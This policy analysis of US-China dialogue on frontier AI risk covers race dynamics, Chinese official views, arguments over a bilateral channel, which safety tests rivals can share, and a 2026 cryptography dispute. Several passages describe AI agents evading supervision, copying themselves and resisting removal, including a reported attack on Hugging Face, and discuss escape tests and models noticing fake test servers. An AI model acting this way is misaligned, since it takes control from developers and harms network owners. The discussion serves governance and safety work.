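A government that thinks its rival is as likely to rush as to be careful will rush, since rushing yields 2.5 on average and care yields 2. If only its belief changes, and it now thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will be careful, it will be careful too, since care now yields 3.2 and rushing 2.8. Two governments that would both prefer to be careful can end up rushing, with 2 each instead of 4, because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

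Now suppose that rushing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting military or economic lead. Rushing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a government that is certain its rival will be careful does better by rushing. Both sides therefore rush and get 2 each, even if they have promised to be careful.

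The payoffs in this second game have to change. The governments could agree on limits with penalties, or one could show the other that rushing is more dangerous than it thinks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, recommends honestly showing China what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. If the evidence on the Hugging Face attack convinced Chinese officials that a rushed model could act against its own developer, they might expect to gain less from rushing, even if neither government had promised anything.

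Repetition can also help. If the two sides play the second game repeatedly, each can threaten to rush in every later round once the other has rushed. A side that rushes first then gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so neither side gains by rushing as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the threat works only if each side can see what the other did, and if the first rush doesn't end in a lasting victory or a catastrophe.

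In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a problem that applies even to the first game. A side that secretly intends to rush gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes, so it too wants the rival to be careful. It will therefore promise care as readily as an honest side would, and the rival learns almost nothing about its intentions from the promise. The promise may still do some good, because a side that expects to be believed gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. But the rival can't tell from the promise alone whether the side will keep it.

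Sheehan's case for dialogue partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on promises. He accepts that American officials cannot take Chinese assurances at face value, but he thinks a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. A delegation that had never tested a model for dangerous abilities would struggle to answer detailed questions about how its tests had failed. Good answers are better evidence than a promise, but they show only that a government knows how to be careful, which Sheehan acknowledges doesn't guarantee that it will act.

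It isn't clear which game the two governments think they are in. Bessent's remark in September fits the first, because he cited Chinese behaviour as his reason for not pausing. Trump's comments seemed to fit the second better. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he was saying that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He may have changed his mind about the value of the lead, or he may have overstated what a friendly meeting achieved.

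The game also treats each country as a single player. Thorbecke thinks that American developers cite China as their reason for racing, but that the strongest pressure on them comes from one another. If so, a dialogue could convince each government that the other was being careful, but the companies would keep racing until a government made them stop.

### How seriously Beijing takes the risk

There is growing evidence that Chinese leaders don't regard frontier risk as a Western invention. If they did, all four arguments would be weaker. In July, safety was one of the four main points of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that an official Chinese safety framework includes a warning about a self-accelerating trend in AI. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier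 AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

The most striking statement came in an essay published on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, published under the name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version on 27 November that kept the passage.

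There are several reasons not to read too much into the essay. The warning takes up one sentence of a long text, which also covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Party publications have also carried different views. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, another party theory magazine, that AI is a tool without a will of its own, and that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement.

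Beijing's concern about the risk doesn't make it receptive to American warnings either. Thorbecke reports that it has dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. In the same July speech, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept", the phrase Chinese officials use to criticise measures such as export controls. Safety practice at Chinese companies is also uneven. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results alongside any model they released in the past year.

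The essay's recommendations do not fit well with what American supporters of a dedicated channel want. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive clubs for the lack of trust between major powers, and does not call for slower development. Because full consensus is not yet possible, the essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and moving to harder ones later.

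## The case against a dedicated channel, and the case for wider forums

Objections to a dedicated channel come from Washington, from Beijing and from people who would rather see the United Nations lead. Most of these critics object to the talks' purpose, possible downsides or participants, and few want the two governments to stop talking altogether.

### The American fear of losing the lead

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States, but he doesn't think the risks on their agenda are the worst ones. He told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," and put this above concerns about safety or jobs (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric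 ahead of upcoming meeting*).

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire expects that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security, and he thinks the threat grows as the gap between the two countries shrinks. McGuire led AI policy toward China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations.

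Anthropic argues that the American lead also protects safety. According to Domino Theory, the company wrote in a policy memo released during the May summit that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products faster and would spend less time making them safe. Both governments might also put off regulation for fear of falling behind. If that is right, even someone who cares only about preventing accidents should want that lead to be large. The mechanism is plausible, although Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy it recommends.

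Sceptics see several ways talks could shrink America's lead. American officials might accept guardrails that slow the United States more than China. Trump has resisted guardrails for this reason, and on 14 September he wrote that the only one the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Chinese negotiators might also press for advanced chips or learn American secrets during the meetings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said in May that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft, Semafor reports.

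The sceptics' best evidence is the Geneva meeting of 2024. Even a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) that favours talking concedes that Geneva "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Many people who have negotiated with China expect little better now. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials and six AI safety specialists to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The safety specialists were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

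Kimmel found his respondents through his own contacts and referrals, so the survey records the opinions of thirteen people in one network. The difference between the groups is still believable, because the former officials had watched talks collapse over Taiwan and other crises, whereas unofficial dialogues can often continue through such crises.

Supporters reply that a modest channel would reduce the United States' lead very little, because comparing safety tests does not oblige anyone to slow down. The Trump administration already reviews new models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes as only nominally voluntary, so its officials could discuss existing practice without accepting new limits. Kimmel adds that the governments already discuss export controls in economic talks and can leave that subject there.

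Trump's conduct in September supports this reply. Hours before he met Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was partly right about China. Beijing had dismissed calls for a slowdown, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called that day for AI to remain "always under human control". By the next evening the White House had announced the dialogue and the incident channel, so Trump evidently saw no conflict between them and the American lead.

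Some supporters hope the dialogue will lead to more than an exchange of methods. Mark MacCarthy wrote in July that it could become a step back from an "all-out battle for AI supremacy". In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and on global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Sceptical officials who believe that the lead matters more than anything else will see such hopes as a sign that even limited talks could lead to larger concessions.

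Bessent has argued against giving up the US lead in AI in exchange for talks, but not against talking. He said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks".

### McGuire's plan to talk and apply pressure

McGuire also favours talks under certain conditions. He wants them to deal only with safety, and he wants the United States to tighten its chip controls at the same time. His eventual aim is an agreement that limits what China builds. The plan rests on four claims:

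1. China will not accept limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.
2. Tighter chip controls could widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
3. China would then feel threatened enough by American models to accept limits on its own, in return for modest limits on the American side.
4. China would keep the agreement because it would expect superior American AI to catch any cheating.

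McGuire rejects two alternatives. The United States could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, or wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind. He takes the second idea from the Cold War. By his account, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and within a year the two governments had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have not had a comparable scare.

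In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, in which the two sides trade concessions. They would consider red lines or limits on releasing models only after the two sides had built up some trust.

McGuire is less impatient than their summary makes him sound. He wrote that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for a later agreement, not to reach one. McGuire and his critics at Brookings agree that chips should stay off the agenda, but they differ over where the dialogue should lead. According to Domino Theory, the industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks that a public strategy of denying China technology will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, would consider looser controls in exchange for a safety pact.

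The third claim in McGuire's plan is the weakest, and his own evidence counts against it. He argues that China distrusts arms control and cites Chinese military strategists who call it a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. But China has been far behind the United States in nuclear weapons since it first built them, and it has never agreed to limit the size of its arsenal. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from behind, and considers this the stronger parallel to AI. Moscow signed its first agreement with Washington to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A wider gap in AI might therefore make Beijing race harder. McGuire could answer that no nuclear gap ever grew as fast as the AI gap might, and there is no close historical test of that.

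The plan would also take time. If Chinese progress stopped, the American lead would grow by one month every month, so it would take ten months to grow from eight months to eighteen. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, it would take twenty months. Neither country would be under any agreed limit in the meantime, even though McGuire himself says that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months.

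McGuire also said human control of nuclear weapons was probably "a class of one", the only area of military AI in which both powers would give up an advantage. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions more generally. If China confirms this, McGuire was too pessimistic about what Beijing will promise, though not necessarily about whether it will keep its promises.

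### Chinese suspicions of containment

Beijing officially supports the dialogue, so Chinese critics mostly attack American motives and terms. They mainly suspect that Washington uses the language of safety to hold China back. In a June article by People's Daily Online (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global position. Li said that because openly blocking trade and science wins little support, some Americans now portray the Chinese AI industry as a national security threat to justify containment.

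Other scholars in the article add a commercial motive. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University pointed to a lobbying group, Build American AI, that had hired a marketing firm to pay for social media posts praising American AI and portraying China's as a danger. Lu said such campaigns protect American companies' market share. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said the abuse of security arguments had made it harder for countries to cooperate on assessing risk.

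Chinese officials use similar language. In April, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). When American executives called in September for the two countries to slow down together, he said that "fear-mongering" would only hamper sound global governance.

Bessent gave these critics more material in May, when he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then rolling them out to the world. Three research assistants at a Fudan University centre took this as a bid to write global norms. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. It is easier to check whether a shipment of chips has arrived than whether a promise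 to be careful has been kept. But using this test would bring chips into the talks, which McGuire and his critics at Brookings both want to avoid.

A country that is behind also has reasons to dislike transparency and limits, whatever the other side's motives. Inspections would show its rival where it is weak, and a freeze would make the gap permanent. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If both governments froze production at current levels, China would be agreeing to stay that far behind. Kimmel and McGuire, who use China's nuclear policy to explain its attitude to AI, are both former American officials, so their comparison is an American interpretation of Chinese conduct, not Beijing's own explanation.

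These suspicions have some basis. McGuire openly recommends combining safety talks with maximum pressure on China's AI industry, and Chinese officials can read his article. However, he no longer works for the government, and the administration negotiating with China approved limited exports of a fairly advanced Nvidia chip in January.

The best reply to the Chinese sceptics is that China may gain more than the United States from an exchange about testing, because its models trail American ones by some months. American testers could explain which abilities worried them and how they found those abilities, and Chinese developers would then know what to look for before releasing a similar model. Such an exchange would not freeze anything, and it would require less new openness from China than a limit would, because Chinese companies already publish most of their leading models for anyone to download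 and examine.

Several of the critics accept part of this. Li Yan named the misuse of large models as a danger that all countries share, and the Fudan researchers concluded that dialogue was worth having because the conditions for broader cooperation were so poor. Xiao also criticizes Beijing. As of early September, it had asked for technical talks without politics but had not publicly set out its own agenda, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. If Beijing fears an American agenda, it could reduce that danger by proposing its own.

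Xiao also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. A Chinese sceptic would see the American move to tighten chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting as confirmation of their doubts.

### Letting the United Nations lead

Supporters of a wider forum point out that frontier AI could harm people everywhere, including in countries that build no frontier models. A pathogen designed with the help of an American model could kill people in Peru or Kenya. If Washington and Beijing alone decide which precautions are good enough, most people at risk have no say.

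The Chinese government often argues for wider forums. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs called the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative international organisation, and warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources. In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The UN's scientific panel has also suggested a role for the UN.

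Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows why other governments might worry. Its defence scheme, Project Glasswing, had reached only 15 countries by July, but criminals with a similar model could attack hospitals and banks in any country. Rules that keep powerful models away from dangerous users could create the same problem on a larger scale, because the two leading countries would decide who counted as safe.

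China also has its own interests in a UN-led system. PBS noted in 2024 that such a system could sideline the United States. In July 2026 a Chinese state television reporter asked a foreign ministry spokesman about claims that China was courting developing countries to gain dominance in AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). But the argument about who bears the risk does not depend on China's motives.

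Beijing treats the UN and the bilateral dialogue as compatible. When Guo stressed the UN's central role in September, he also called exchanges with the United States "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Wide forums have two serious weaknesses in dealing with frontier risk. They are slow, and their members tend to drop the subject. The UN talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. The first two sessions of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are ten months apart, and if hacking ability doubles every four months, as McGuire says, it will grow more than fivefold in that time. The areas of agreement at the first session did not include severe risk. In Sun's speech, safety is similarly one of four themes, alongside open innovation,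 cultural exchange and global governance.

American opposition is a further obstacle, since a forum can do little to make frontier developers safer if the country with the most of them rejects it. In an article summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, some Chinese experts argue that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries toward an effective system.

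Bilateral talks have not moved much faster, though. Between the Geneva and New York talks, the UN set up its scientific panel, and the panel reported on severe risk. It could do so because its members were experts who did not need 193 governments to approve each finding.

A wide forum and a narrow channel also suit different jobs. If an American agent is breaking into a Chinese power company's network, an official in Washington needs to reach someone in Beijing within the hour and may have to share details that would help other attackers. No assembly of governments can do this well. But a definition of a serious incident will have more authority if more countries help write it, and many of them will need to know when an incident affects their own networks.

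MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with talks between two countries. They suggest that these could later grow into a network of specialised regulators from many countries, provided that it kept to exchanging methods and did not make rules. Expanding this way would address the complaint about who gets to attend, but it would not satisfy governments that want a vote on the rules.

### The facts in dispute

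Critics and supporters of a dedicated channel disagree partly about values, such as how much say smaller countries should have. They also disagree about facts, so evidence could change some minds.

Blumenthal expects Chinese participants to come away from talks with American technology, while Chinese critics worry that talks would expose their own country's weaknesses. Both could happen in the same meeting. How much each side would learn depends on what the other side's officials have to disclose to compare tests, which varies by topic.

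They also differ over whether either government would believe a warning. Kimmel writes that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Even if someone answers next time, a Chinese official who sees American talk of AI risk as fear-mongering may suspect that a warning about a Chinese model is the first step toward sanctions.

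The widest disagreement is over whether the governments can carry out what they promise. McGuire thinks China would be unlikely to honour limits and that nobody could verify them. Kimmel cites a 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets online for commercial gain, which failed partly because neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise action. The governments would have to build those agencies even if they trusted each other completely.

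## Whether rivals can discuss frontier risks without revealing secrets

American and Chinese delegates can discuss a good deal about frontier risk without giving away secrets. The safest topics are general, but governments are often least willing to share the details that would help the other side most. Delegates could leak knowledge of how to build systems with dangerous or military uses (proliferation) or reveal what their own country's systems can do (capability disclosure).

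### Why safety knowledge is sensitive

Safety researchers learn things that could also help someone build or use a dangerous system. To find out how much a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, they try to draw out its full ability by changing its instructions or giving it extra training. A rival that learned these techniques could get more out of its own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give a harmless example. Adding the words "think step by step" to a model's instructions greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now include them in their models' standing instructions. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure progress towards it.

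A test result is sensitive because it shows what a model can do. Companies sometimes publish results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Delegates can also reveal results by accident. IAPS warns that if a participant mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models now pose that danger. A delegation that talks mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks can give the same impression, rightly or wrongly.

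Knowing a system's weakness helps an attacker exploit it. If a delegate explains that an AI system in the power grid fails when it receives unusual data, a hostile listener knows what to send it. A weakness in encryption can be useful to spies even before anyone can exploit it, because they can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The US National Security Agency has warned that America's adversaries already do this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

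Disclosing capabilities can also calm a rivalry by correcting exaggerated fears. IAPS compares two mathematical models of an AI race. In the older one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, more information increases the danger only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Both models assume that developers are perfectly consistent decision-makers, so IAPS puts more weight on the ordinary security worry that a rival will exploit what it learns.

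### Classification, company secrecy and export law

A delegate may face three separate barriers to discussing a subject that people call too secret to raise with China, and removing one leaves the others in place.

Governments classify information when they decide that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people with official clearance may see it, and they may not reveal it even if a newspaper has already printed it. The government can declassify the information or authorise a particular disclosure, so officials usually settle what they may say before a meeting. A professor without clearance normally has no classified information to leak, but also can't tell a Chinese colleague whether a rumour is true.

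More of what Americans know about frontier models may now be classified. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An intelligence agency is more likely than a civilian testing body to classify its results. If it does, the Treasury officials who lead the dialogue with China would need permission to discuss those results.

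Company secrecy rests on contracts and commercial interest. An employee of an American developer may not describe an unreleased model to anyone outside the company, including staff of another American developer. IAPS notes that companies may keep employees away from unofficial dialogues for fear they will reveal what the company has achieved. Company secrecy also constrains officials, who learn much of what they know from companies that cooperate voluntarily. A company might stop sharing its results with Washington if it thought Washington would pass them to Beijing.

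Export control law restricts the transfer of listed goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, even if the material is unclassified. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even if both people are in Boston. The rules generally exempt published information, which gives academics a good deal of freedom. Bucknall and colleagues say that researchers with unpublished work usually check their partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, an American register of restricted items that includes encryption software.

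Governments can also make exceptions. The Biden administration let American companies work with Chinese ones on technical standards, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts topics by how far the two countries' policies overlap rather than by secrecy.

Suppose a Chinese scientist asks an American official, a company researcher and a professor how a new model found a flaw in some widely used software. The official knows the answer from a classified briefing. The company researcher helped run the test but signed a confidentiality agreement. The professor has worked out a similar method herself but hasn't published it, and she needs to check whether export law lets her explain it. All three decline to answer, and declassifying the briefing would free only the official to speak. China has its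 own laws on state secrets and exports, so the scientist would face similar limits when answering the Americans' questions.

### Two attempts to sort topics by risk

IAPS published its list of topics for Track 2 talks in May 2024. For each topic, IAPS asked whether discussing it would help a rival build AI with more offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities, and whether it would reveal a country's level of such abilities against its government's wishes. IAPS found something to discuss under all seven of its themes, provided participants avoided certain details.

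| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside testing | Details of how one company audits its models |
| National rules | Lessons from each country's regulation | Which risks are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Possible institutions and red lines | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
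| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | When researchers should withhold findings; possible joint institutions | How companies protect their models from theft |
| Paths to catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | Problems seen only in unreleased models |
| Safety techniques | Detecting abnormal behaviour; keeping AI systems from seeking power; making them safe when they interact | Techniques that also make a model more useful |
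| Safety tests | Rules for auditors; tests for evading human oversight | Tests for offensive abilities |

The most useful part of the list is its distinction between tests for offensive abilities and tests for evasion. The first kind might measure how much a model knows about biological weapons, and the second whether a model can escape its developer's supervision. IAPS considers evasion safer to discuss because it is hard to see how a rival could use a system that escapes supervision as a weapon against another country.

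That reasoning was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an agent that evades supervision can also be an attacker. A hostile state might want an agent that copies itself and resists removal from a rival's network. Tests for evasion are probably still safer to share than tests for bioweapon knowledge, because a state that released such an agent might lose control of it too.

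Bucknall and colleagues looked at joint research, which can involve shared equipment as well as conversation, and asked whether working together would:

1. advance the most capable AI in the world, including its harmful abilities;
2. help the rival more than one's own side;
3. expose sensitive information about other technology, such as a country's digital infrastructure;
4. give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into shared software.

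They applied these questions to four areas of research and judged two of them easier for rivals than the others.

| Area | Verdict | Main reason | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Easier | They can confirm a claim without uncovering new facts about a model | Inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
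| Shared infrastructure | Harder | The same computers and software can serve harmful purposes | A partner might tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Harder | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it | Cyber tests may require secret knowledge |

Each of these broad verdicts has exceptions. Evaluations are a harder area, but a test for false or biased content reveals little of military value. Some shared testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, carries few of the dangers of a shared computing centre. Conversely, verification is easier only if the method checks an agreed claim. A tool that confirms how much computing power a company used to train a model need not reveal how the company built the model, but an inspector walking through the data centre would see much more.

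Both papers give informed judgements, but neither tested them by observing real meetings. IAPS also left out espionage made possible by attending a dialogue, such as the hacking of a participant's laptop, so the papers only partly address Senator Blumenthal's fear of intellectual property theft. Two contributors to the Bucknall paper worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and has an interest in showing that such exchanges are safe. Still, the paper did not approve everything it considered, and it did not try to measure whether the benefits of cooperation outweigh the dangers.

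American and Chinese scientists already publish some AI safety research together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American research in the field has no foreign co-author. A government weighing the risk of leaks should ask what a dialogue would reveal beyond this published work.

### One topic from start to finish

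Two delegations might, for example, discuss testing whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. Both governments say that AI must remain under human control, and IAPS puts such tests in its lower-risk group.

The proliferation risk comes mainly from the tools used to run the test. To see whether a model can copy itself, testers may give it software that helps it plan and act alone for hours. The same software would help anyone build a better AI agent for any purpose. The delegations can avoid most of this risk by discussing what the test measures without sharing the software.

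Rivals would find it harder to avoid revealing how capable their models are. Some advice on testing makes sense only for models above a certain level of ability, so offering it implies having such a model. For instance, an American who warned that models now notice a particular kind of fake server would reveal something about the models she had tested. To avoid this, both sides could test a model that anyone can download, such as one of the leading Chinese open models. They could then compare results in detail without mentioning anything unreleased.

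Sharing a test seems unlikely to advance AI worldwide, because a test measures an ability and doesn't create it. Developers might treat a hard test as a target, but few have a reason to advertise that their models can escape. Helping the rival is a greater concern. The instructions or extra training that bring out a model's full ability could be new to the other side, so the delegations should leave them out of what they share.

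The test need not expose other sensitive technology if it uses an invented network. Copying the layout of a real bank or power company would make the test more realistic, but it would show a rival how that network works. Each delegation can run the test on its own computers and bring only the results, so that neither side gets a chance to do harm. Both sides could trust results from a joint laboratory more, but each would have to guard against tampering.

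After these cuts, the delegations can agree on what counts as a successful copy, how much human help to allow, which records to keep and how to prevent a real escape during the test. They would not exchange their strongest methods for making a model succeed, so a Chinese laboratory could follow the agreed procedure honestly and still miss an ability that an American laboratory would find.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

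The two papers covered tests and techniques. In December 2026, American officials faced a case in which AI had found weaknesses in technology that billions of people use.

Encryption protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The two companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

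Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical weakness isn't necessarily a working attack. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had made similar but more limited progress, and all three had told the government.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports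 and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They defended continued testing because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

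On that point they cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had argued the day before that being cautious about disclosing discoveries is different from slowing discovery. She welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she thought slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

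Her argument is convincing as a case against relying on secrecy for long. The companies won't say when they made their discoveries, but they were already talking to the government in the summer. With the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

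This estimate is rough, because Epoch's measure covers general ability, and finding such weaknesses also takes specialists and computing power. If it is about right, keeping the methods secret will help defenders for a while but may not give them enough time. A pause could also help by leaving less for spies to steal, but it would delay the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

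Anthropic handled earlier findings differently. In July 2026 it published details of two attacks its researchers found with a Mythos model (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither affected systems in use. The difference between July and December fits a reasonable rule of publishing a weakness if nobody depends on the affected system and withholding the details if many people do.

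### What an American delegate could tell a Chinese one

An American delegate could repeat what Washington has already published. On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used for websites. A Chinese delegate would learn little from this, since Beijing Daily reported the American warnings the next day.

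The American delegate could not safely say which encryption methods have the newly discovered weaknesses, how the models found them or how much computing power an attack would need. Even denials could reveal something. If a Chinese official named five methods and the American ruled out four, the official would suspect the fifth. The American would do better to decline all such questions, including harmless ones.

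All three barriers could apply. The public doesn't know whether the government has classified the findings, but an official who learned of them through the NSA would need permission to discuss them. A company employee would have to follow the companies' decision to restrict access. A professor who worked out an unpublished attack would have to consider export law, because encryption technology is on the American control list. Independent cryptographers who know only the published research would be the easiest to include, but they could not answer the questions that interest China most.

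The two governments' interests conflict more over encryption than over runaway AI. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might benefit from a weakness in Chinese encryption. A Chinese official might suspect that American advice on upgrading was meant to steer China towards methods the NSA could break. Both governments still want to keep criminals out of their banks, and public American advice may help Chinese banks too, but neither has a clear interest in telling the other everything it knows.

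The delegates could more usefully discuss how to handle the next discovery, including how long defenders should have before researchers publish a weakness, who should learn of it first, and how developers can keep their models from helping criminals attack old encryption. IAPS rates publication rules as a lower-risk topic, and delegates can discuss them without describing any particular weakness. The United States can also draw on its recent mistakes. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages from the government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

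### What Washington shared with Moscow

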